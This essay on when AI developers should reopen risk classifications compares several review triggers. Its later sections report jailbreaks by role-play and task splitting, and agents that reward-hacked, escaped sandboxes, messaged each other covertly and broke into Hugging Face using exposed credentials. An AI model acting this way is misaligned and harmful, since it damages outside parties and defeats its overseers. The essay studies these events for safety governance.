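The first sign would catch changes that the capability rules missed, because a rival's better model, a price cut and a free retry program all lower the cost of a message. The developer also wouldn't have to guess at a date. The research organisation Epoch AI (2025) estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. If a personal message took $10 of computation today, its cost would fall below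 a dollar in about a year at the slow end of that range and in about four months at the fast end. No single review date suits both rates, but a monthly check takes little effort and works for either.

The other signs are harder to use. A developer can't read strangers' email or see banks' records, so it needs figures from companies that may publish them late or not at all. Small samples also raise false alarms. If 60% of campaign messages resemble another one, fewer than half of the messages in a random sample of 25 will do so about 15% of the time. With a sample of 100, this happens about 2% of the time. The bank figures also reveal a problem only after criminals have begun to exploit it.

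When an assumption behind a classification fails, the developer must reopen the classification but need not make it stricter. If campaign messages no longer look alike but banks still stop nearly every fraudulent payment, the old classification may still be right. The review must then check whether the remaining defences can handle the extra attempts, because the email filter used to stop many of them before they reached a bank.

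Reopening a record only when one of its assumptions fails can also save work. Suppose a developer has 50 records of lesser harms, each with four assumptions, and each assumption has an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one of a record's assumptions fails is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so the developer would reopen about 17 records a year. Reviewing all 50 every six months would mean 100 reviews a year. In reality, failures would cluster, since one cheap and reliable model could invalidate the cost assumption in a dozen fraud records in the same week.

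The biggest weakness of using failed assumptions as triggers is that people don't write down what they take for granted. Someone drafting a phishing record in 2022, for example, probably wouldn't have noted the assumption that criminals get tired. Staff can find more of these assumptions by imagining that the classification has turned out badly wrong and explaining how it happened, which tends to bring out premises that a direct question doesn't. They will still miss some, so a developer that relies on assumptions also needs occasional fixed review dates.

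### How chemical plants combine the two

American chemical plants have worked under both kinds of trigger since the 1990s. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process-safety rule (29 CFR 1910.119) covers plants that handle large quantities of certain dangerous substances. The operator must analyse what could go wrong in each process, and a team must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process.

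Between those dates, the rule requires a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, the operator must consider its technical basis and its effect on safety, and decide who must authorise it. The operator must also inform and train affected workers before the process restarts. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the original design specification. A new pump built to the old specification needs no review, but a more powerful pump does, even if it fits the same pipes.

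The 1974 disaster at Flixborough, England, shows why a modest change can deserve this much effort. Workers took a cracked reactor out of a line of six and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe, so that the plant could keep making the same product from the same chemicals. Nobody properly checked the design of the connection. It failed two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people.

AI developers could borrow the structure, but five years is too long between reviews. An ability that doubles every four months would double fifteen times in five years, growing more than 30,000 times. "Replacement in kind" is also harder to apply, because a model has no design specification complete enough to compare with. In the earlier fraud example, the updated version wrote the same messages and refused the same requests as the old one, so it would have passed as a replacement in kind on any test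 that didn't include long tasks.

A related Environmental Protection Agency rule (40 CFR 68.36) covers the effects of an accident outside the plant. Operators must estimate how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach and review the estimate at least every five years. They must also redo it within six months of a change at the plant that might be expected to increase or decrease that distance by a factor of two or more. AI developers' frameworks contain no comparable requirement to reassess a risk that has shrunk.

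### What Boeing reassessed

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented recent case of a company changing a system without revising its hazard classification. Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air.

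Boeing originally designed MCAS for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. It acted only when the aircraft met the air at a steep angle and was under a strong g-force, and it could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test flights showed that the aircraft also handled poorly close to a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single bad reading from an angle sensor could now activate it in ordinary flight.

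Boeing tested how the aircraft handled with the stronger version of MCAS, but it did not adequately re-examine what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. It had classified that failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Indonesia's accident investigators wrote in their final report (2019) that, because of this rating, Boeing did not have to do detailed failure analyses that the two higher levels require. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as the design changed, or adequately reviewed the assumptions behind the design.

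One of those assumptions was that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had checked this in a simulator by moving the tail directly, without simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms and warnings that a faulty sensor sets off at the same time. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. But according to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". The committee concluded that Boeing had withheld this result from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and pilots.

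Only some of the people who needed to know about the stronger version of MCAS did. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General (2020) reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they didn't. In March 2016, a Boeing technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS.

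A review date like those used in chemical plants wouldn't have prevented the first crash, which happened about two and a half years after the redesign. A rule like the one on replacements in kind might have, since a system with four times the authority clearly didn't meet the old specification. The simulator result is a harder case for anyone who favours triggers based on assumptions, because Boeing had a measurement that contradicted the number attached to its assumption and still didn't change the classification. A developer that puts a one-dollar limit in its phishing record should also decide who checks the price, whom that person must tell, and who outside the team will learn that the limit has been passed.

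### When the product hasn't changed

Boeing changed its own aircraft, so people inside the company knew about the change and could have reported it. But an AI developer's phishing classification can fail because of a rival's model, a price cut or an outside tool. In those cases none of the developer's engineers has proposed a change, so a procedure that begins with such a proposal never starts.

A mild form of this problem arises when a town grows around a chemical plant. If a builder puts 500 houses next to the plant, the reach of an explosion stays the same, but many more people live within it. The EPA's six-month rule applies to changes at the plant, so the new houses don't trigger it, and the operator may not count the new neighbours until the next five-yearly review. That delay is tolerable because houses take years to build and anyone can see them going up. A rival AI developer's price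 cut takes effect the same day, and the criminals who benefit from it are harder to spot.

Unlike chemicals, criminals also respond to safeguards. When a developer improves its classifier, some fraudsters will split their requests into smaller pieces or move to another model, so the improvement can make an assumption out of date. The classifier then receives and blocks fewer requests that look like phishing, as it would if fraudsters had given up, so the safeguard seems to be working very well. For this reason, the third sign in the phishing table uses test campaigns run by the developer's own staff, although the number of blocked requests would have been easier to collect.

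## Observed misuse as the trigger

Some people would reopen a risk classification only when investigators find that somebody has misused a model in a way the classification doesn't account for. Large developers already employ such investigators. They review what suspicious accounts do and compare findings with other companies, so they can often tell whether fraudsters have given up or found a way round a classifier.

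The best argument for waiting for observed misuse is that attackers do things reviewers don't predict. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who steal customers' access keys to Claude and use them to run attacks. The thief gets free computation, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. No test of Claude's abilities would have revealed this weakness, which lies in how customers store their keys. Key theft also makes account bans less useful, because the ban falls on the victim and the thief moves to another key.

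Real cases also show which part of a crime matters most. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that targeted Indonesian men with an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. OpenAI's investigators thought that targeted social media ads had done much to bring in victims, which suggests that the advertising platform was a good place to stop the scam. A reviewer imagining the scam in advance would probably have worried about the chatbot instead.

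Waiting for observed misuse also saves reviewers from studying schemes that criminals never adopt. Suppose a team can think of 100 new ways to commit fraud with a model, criminals will adopt five of them in the next year, and each review takes two weeks. Reviewing only those five reduces the work from 200 weeks to ten. The saving is worthwhile if the first cases do little damage.

Finally, a real case can show which safeguard failed. Anthropic found that a group it links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they no longer did. Such an attacker now needs much less effort to get past defences that rely on recognising known malware. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that skill in coordinating AI agents now distinguishes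 dangerous users from the rest better than technical skill does, and it updated its classifiers accordingly.

For lesser harms, observed misuse has an advantage over capability tests as a trigger, because investigators already look at ordinary fraud, which the frameworks mostly leave out. OpenAI says its safety teams use investigators' findings to improve their threat models and detection. That is close to reopening a classification, but OpenAI doesn't say that the teams must reopen one after any particular finding.

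### From faster attacks to automated ones

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) gave a fairly reassuring account of hacking. Since February 2024, the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds that broke its rules. In the hacking cases, it found no new tactics and no evidence that its models had given attackers novel offensive abilities. It described attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". The models refused openly malicious requests, so people developing malware asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

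OpenAI's tone had changed by April 2026. Its policy paper *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) said that malicious actors were using AI to scale attacks, lower barriers to entry and increase sophistication. But OpenAI's threat reports from that year give little help in dating the change. The February report dealt mainly with scams and influence operations, and the June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covered only influence operations.

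Google's assessments changed less steadily. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* said attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were deploying new kinds of malware that use AI while running. The February 2026 edition emphasised productivity gains again. The next edition, in May, described AI use on an "industrial scale" and the first case in which Google believed a criminal group had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

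In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). It had seen one attacker use AI agents to help plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. Ten weeks later, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Google reported the first attackers it knew of who had fully automated both finding and exploiting flaws.

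Even then, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale", rather than using groundbreaking methods. OpenAI had reached much the same judgement a year earlier, when attackers had automated far less of the work.

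A lack of new methods is therefore a poor reason to leave a classification alone. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack customers who haven't installed the fix. Before AI, this took time and skill, so customers usually had a while to catch up. Google now reports agents that compare the versions, build an attack and test it. Suppose customers take ten days on average to install a fix, and attackers used to need three weeks. If agents let attackers do it in one day, customers are exposed for about nine days on average, even though the method is old. A classification that assumed customers would install fixes before attacks began would need reopening.

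Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a change in who carries out attacks. A political hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have required a skilled team a year earlier. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI agents had stolen. Anthropic also wrote that obscurity no longer gives systems much protection, as Carlini and colleagues had forecast in May 2025. On the view that cost and the type of attacker matter, these findings are enough to reopen the classification of hacking. Someone who reserves review for new and severe threats could reply that the thefts and espionage in the report are serious but fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

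### Two cases from Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code, its agentic coding tool, to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort money from them. The operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, according to The Japan Times (2025). The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

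The Hacker News (2025) reports that Claude made some of the tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take and, after analysing victims' finances, how much the criminal should demand. Three months earlier, Carlini and colleagues had argued that models would let criminals search each victim's files for the most profitable threat. The case showed that a criminal had started to use a model for this work. It didn't establish that such attacks were cheap enough to be worth running against small victims, since the demands were large.

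The second case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and published its findings on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News reports that some of the intrusions succeeded.

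Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers got past its safeguards by pretending to be a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. They also split the attacks into separate tasks, according to the campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The classifier in the invented phishing record had the same weakness.

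The percentage suggests a large saving in labour. If every step takes equal effort and the model's work needs no checking, then

targets per attacker, compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − share of work done by the model)

If Claude does 80% of the work, the same people can attack five times as many targets, and if it does 90%, ten times as many. But Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found working credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. If checking a step takes a tenth of the effort of doing it, they can attack only about 3.6 times as many targets at 80% and 5.3 times as many at 90%. The steps surely also differ in the skill they need. Choosing a target and deciding whether to go ahead may need more skill than a hundred routine commands.

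AI CERTs, a certification company, notes that some researchers pointed to the claim's lack of independent validation. Only Anthropic had the full logs, so nobody else could recount the steps to check the 80 to 90% figure. The complaint resurfaced after Anthropic published its September 2026 report, when The National (2026) quoted a social media user who accused the company of making claims that "cannot be verified" and the press of repeating them without asking questions.

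A company that sells a powerful model may gain from stories about its power, but it also has reason to avoid publicising spies' misuse of its product. A developer deciding whether to reopen a classification doesn't need to know exactly how much of the work Claude did. If Claude had done only half, the formula would still give each attacker twice as many targets. The developer has more need to know whether the campaign took place roughly as Anthropic described, and outside investigators could help to settle that without access to every log.

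### Which signal came first

The history of AI hacking from August 2025 to September 2026 lets us compare the four triggers. Several of the measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which, like METR, estimates a time horizon, but for hacking tasks and usually at 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025 that would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

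| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic reports the extortion operation |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports GTG-1002, which it had detected in mid-September |
| November 2025 | AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 8 months |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution |
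| February 2026 | AISI shortens its estimate to 4.7 months, which it publishes in May |
| April 2026 | AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical |

In this sequence, misuse came more than five months before OpenAI's first High classification. But when Anthropic published GTG-1002, it wrote that its own evaluations had already shown hacking ability doubling in six months. The public record doesn't show whether those results would have led Anthropic to reopen anything before the extortion case did.

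The table below shows when each trigger would first have applied to a developer that had treated its classification of hacking as settled in July 2025. The rules in the last two rows are invented.

| Trigger | First applies | What the developer would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of its own models | August 2025 for Anthropic; not by October 2025 for OpenAI, judging by its report | Review the safeguards that the attacker had got past |
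| Misuse of any developer's models | August 2025 | Check whether its own models and safeguards would allow the same operation |
| A capability threshold like OpenAI's | 5 February 2026 | Apply the safeguards for High before release |
| A review every January and July | January 2026 | Consider both Anthropic cases and AISI's first estimate together |
| The failure of an assumption that no model can complete a whole network attack alone | April 2026 | Review the threat model, even if the model belongs to a rival |

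The difference between the first two rows matters most for OpenAI. In October 2025 its investigators were still finding only old tactics among its own users, two months after Anthropic had described a more worrying case of extortion. A rule limited to OpenAI's users would have left the classification unchanged, while one that included comparable models, as the EU Code's incident clause does, would have led OpenAI to ask whether its own models could carry out the same extortion.

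Such a review needn't have led to a High rating in August. Neither the extortion case nor GTG-1002 clearly shows a model running a whole operation against a well-defended target, which is OpenAI's example of a High capability. GTG-1002 comes closer, since several targets were large technology companies, but people still directed the campaign and most of the intrusions may have failed. A reviewer might reasonably have kept the rating and strengthened monitoring of users who claim to be security testers.

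AISI's estimates would have helped a developer choose how often to test. Suppose a developer tests every six months and wants a warning before models can reliably complete ten-hour hacking tasks. On the November estimate, ability doubles every 8 months, so it grows by a factor of 1.7 between tests and the alert threshold should be about 5.9 hours. On the February estimate, ability doubles every 4.7 months and grows by a factor of 2.4 between tests, so the threshold should be about 4.1 hours and the earlier one would have been too high.

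Both estimates are uncertain. AISI limited each model's computation to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the times for most tasks in the set are experts' estimates. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

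GTG-1002 was also more dangerous than one would expect from a time horizon of 16 minutes. Attackers can break a long operation into short tasks and use other software to keep track of them. A developer who compared the time horizon with the length of a whole intrusion would have concluded too early that models couldn't help much with intrusions.

The simulated attack in April tested longer operations directly. The model started with access to a small company network that had no active defences. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Even the lowest of these rates would contradict an assumption that no model can complete the attack. A later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model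 release, which supports rules requiring retesting of updated versions.

By August 2026, capability tests were clearly giving earlier warning than misuse. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and it extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It took these steps 25 days before it settled on the Critical rating. Astra had no customers yet, so customer misuse could not have been the trigger. A model can also do damage without a malicious user, as happened in July when another OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

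The sequence therefore suggests that observed misuse is the better trigger for the first change, when criminals and spies began to hand over much of an operation to agents, and that capability tests are better for the second, when a model might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. But this is only one history, and it mixes events at different organisations. A stricter capability test at OpenAI in mid-2025 might have reversed the order.

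### What investigators can't see

Developers see only what people do with their own models. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that investigators get "just a glimpse" of an operation when attackers use several models, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). In one case, Chinese-language users asked ChatGPT about phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead. Google had a similar difficulty with the AI-developed attack on an unknown flaw. It found the attack, but didn't think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

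A refusal can also hide misuse from the developer. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help. If the user hadn't come back, OpenAI might have counted the episode as a success for its safeguards.

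Sharing evidence reduces this problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) reports that a lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate a large scam operation in Cambodia. OpenAI could read the scammers' conversations about victims losing thousands of dollars, but it could not verify the losses. A bank might know about the losses but not that the scammers had used AI. For the phishing record, the developer would need both kinds of information to judge whether cheap personal messages were now reaching people with little to lose.

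The published cases are also a selection. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They are therefore useful for discovering new methods but poor evidence of how common those methods are. The study of 832 banned accounts is broader, but it includes only people Anthropic caught. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The share among all misusers may be lower if requests for malware are easier to detect than, say, requests to summarise a victim's finances.

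Counts of reported cases are an unreliable trigger because they depend on how much misuse investigators detect. Suppose a platform has about 200 fraud operations a year and investigators find 5% of them, or ten. If better detection raises the share to 10% the next year, they will report 20 even though fraud hasn't increased. One well-documented case of a new method is stronger evidence that an assumption has failed. A developer could decide in advance, for example, to reopen its phishing record within 30 days of any confirmed campaign in which agents researched and wrote to each victim individually, even if another developer made the model.

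Other developers may learn of such a case late. Anthropic took about two months from noticing GTG-1002 to publishing its account. Its September 2026 report covers activity it had disrupted as early as December 2025, about nine months before. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost fourfold in nine. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, so some developers may have heard sooner. But a developer relying on published reports could have spent most of those nine months with an outdated threat model.

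Observed misuse is the weakest trigger for rare catastrophes. If a certain kind of attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. Ten years without an attack would therefore be little help in telling whether the annual risk was 1% or 0.1%, and the first attack could kill thousands of people. Fraud is different, because a new method usually harms many people on a small scale before it does damage on a national scale. Investigators can learn from the early cases, although waiting for them means letting those victims be harmed.

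Blocked attempts provide some evidence even about rare harms. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped research that could have led to biological weapons. Such attempts can reveal who is interested and how they disguise their requests, but not whether they would have succeeded with the model's help, which depends on skills and materials that the developer never sees.

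## How reward hacking became a security risk

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Misuse investigators look for people who abuse a model, but nobody had told the agents to attack. The agents were reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting the way it is graded instead of doing what was intended. Reward hacking is one of the oldest flaws in machine learning, and for most of its history it did little more than waste researchers' time and produce meaningless scores.

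### From a boat race to the test computer

The best-known example of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described it in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). The agent they trained found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, instead of finishing the race. On average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

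In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by having people judge short video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers then added lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

With language models, cheating began to involve real computers. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model (September 2024) describes a hacking exercise in which the target program failed to start. The model searched the network, found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the software managing the exercise, and used that software to get the answer. OpenAI called the behaviour benign because it resembled ordinary troubleshooting, but also noted that when the goal proved impossible, the model had gathered more resources and used them in an unexpected way.

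By 2025, reward hacking had become a familiar problem in programming. Anthropic reported in February that Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally wrote code tailored to the tests it had to pass. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but under 1% of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to speed up a program but instead interfered with how the program's speed was measured.

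| Case | What the system could reach | Who bore the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race, 2016 | A simulated boat | The researchers |
| Robot hand, 2017 | A simulated hand, in view of a camera | The researchers and the people judging the clips |
| o1, 2024 | A test network and, by mistake, the software managing the test | OpenAI, which got an invalid result |
| Coding models, 2025 | Project files, tests and sometimes the scoring code | Testers, and programmers who relied on faulty code |

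In each case, someone could fix the task or discard the result. The programmers were the only outsiders, and they could check the code before using it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test in July was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it said it had run the test without the classifiers that protect its products, to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no direct internet access, but could install software through an internal package service. The agents weren't supposed to communicate with one another.

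Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had begun launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another through the package service, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

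Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. They looked for ways to fool this check, and some thought data on Hugging Face might show how the scorer worked. They got into the site with the help of login credentials that users had left exposed online. About 700 agents joined the attack, most of them on 11 July, after one agent showed it could read private files.

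The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

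The agents gained nothing from this effort, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

OpenAI and the outside investigators emphasise different motives. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that attempts to look up solutions online were a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' interest in the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think that understanding the scorer mattered more than stealing answers, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Both are forms of reward hacking, but keeping answers off the internet would help prevent agents from stealing them and do little to stop agents from investigating the scorer.

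The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and relied on AI agents to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the investigation's scope and could redact non-public information. The counts of agents and messages are based on fairly complete data, but the account of motives depends more on what the AI readers selected and how they summarised it.

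### What was old and what was new

The boat and the July agents had the same basic flaw, since both pursued a score by means nobody intended. The o1 case is even closer to that of the July agents, because that model also faced a task it couldn't complete as assigned and turned to the systems around the task.

Training had strengthened the tendency, however. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as training went on. The model was sometimes rewarded when these attempts succeeded. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and scored well.

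This tendency became a danger to other people as models grew more skilled. When a model looks for a way out of its sandbox and finds none, the only result is an odd transcript. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying of a different sandbox escape that earlier models were less persistent, failed to find vulnerabilities and gave up. He objects that a failed search is already a serious warning, because a more capable model may succeed. The July agents found and exploited flaws that the software's makers didn't know about.

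Access mattered too. The boat could not reach anything outside its game, whereas the July agents could use a service connected to the internet. Once online, they used other people's exposed credentials to gain further access.

Coordination is the hardest change to detect by testing one agent at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in needs three separate discoveries and that each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about 0.12%. But if they share what they find, the group needs to make each discovery only once, and its chance of making all three is over 99.9%. This exaggerates the effect, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places. Even so, a test could correctly show that each agent is harmless alone and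 still badly underestimate the risk from the group.

The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it shouldn't harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, calling the activity unethical.

### Why the old classification left a gap

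OpenAI hasn't published a record for reward hacking like the invented one for phishing, but its practice suggests that it treated reward hacking mainly as a fault in training and testing, to be fixed by finding and patching each exploit. It says it had patched the vast majority of the exploits it observed. Computer hacking was in a different category, where the main threat was a person misusing a released model and the safeguards included refusals, classifiers and account bans.

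The July incident fell between hacking and reward hacking. The threat model for hacking didn't fit well because there was no malicious user to refuse or ban. A record for reward hacking would probably have left out several assumptions because they seemed obvious: that a cheating model stays inside the test, that it works alone, and that the worst outcome is a false score.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did little to close the gap. Under it, OpenAI judges the likelihood of severe harm "in the context of deployment", and below the Critical level the framework requires safeguards only before release. The research model was never meant for release. The damage to Hugging Face was also far below the framework's definition of severe harm, so a company that formally reviewed only new and severe threats might not have reviewed reward hacking even after the incident.

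Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI used other models to monitor its agents' reasoning and actions, but says these monitors were "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools". It concentrated them on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered its highest-risk workloads, and they didn't cover the July evaluations. Those evaluations asked highly capable models with reduced safeguards to hack, so it is hard to see why OpenAI considered them lower risk. Presumably it was relying on the sandbox. It had also underestimated the model, as its chief scientist later said.

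OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after seeing what happened. An alert also helps only if staff act on it. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network, but they decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

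Monitors also depend on accurate transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all apparently small trials. The fakes were aimed at the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 7% finding unless OpenAI and the investigators are describing different logs.

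### Which trigger could have reopened the matter

Each kind of trigger could have led OpenAI to reconsider reward hacking before 11 July, but some would have required a rule that few people would have thought to write.

| Trigger | Event that could have set it off | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | OpenAI first treats a model as High in cybersecurity | 5 February 2026 |
| Failed assumption | Staff see agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Late May 2026 |
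| Earlier incident | Staff find that agents have taken over the package service | 5 July 2026 |
| Fixed date | A review every January and July | January or July 2026 |

The High rating would have helped only if OpenAI had connected its classification of hacking to its classification of reward hacking. The two are related because a model that is good at breaking into computers can also do so to cheat. But a rule requiring staff to retest for hacking wouldn't make them reconsider cheating. In this case, the capability test itself was dangerous. A developer that waits for the result before tightening its safeguards is unprotected during the test, so it needs to assume beforehand that the model may do better than expected.

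A review on a fixed schedule would have depended on luck. In January, reviewers would have had the o1 case and considerable evidence of cheating in programming tasks, but none of that cheating had harmed an outside company. A review in the first week of July could have considered the observations from May and the alert of 27 June, if the people who knew about them took part.

The best opportunity to reopen the risk classification came when OpenAI's assumptions about its closed test environments failed. OpenAI had designed them so that agents couldn't reach the internet or talk to one another. By late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team had seen agents do both. The leaders who handled the takeover of the package service in July didn't know about the message board or didn't understand its significance. As with Boeing's simulator result, somebody had the evidence, but it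 didn't change the decision.

OpenAI did act on a different warning. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed and that staff noticed while using a long-running model internally. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before letting some staff use the model again. That amounts to reopening a classification, but it covered only internal use of that model, not the environments in which OpenAI tested others.

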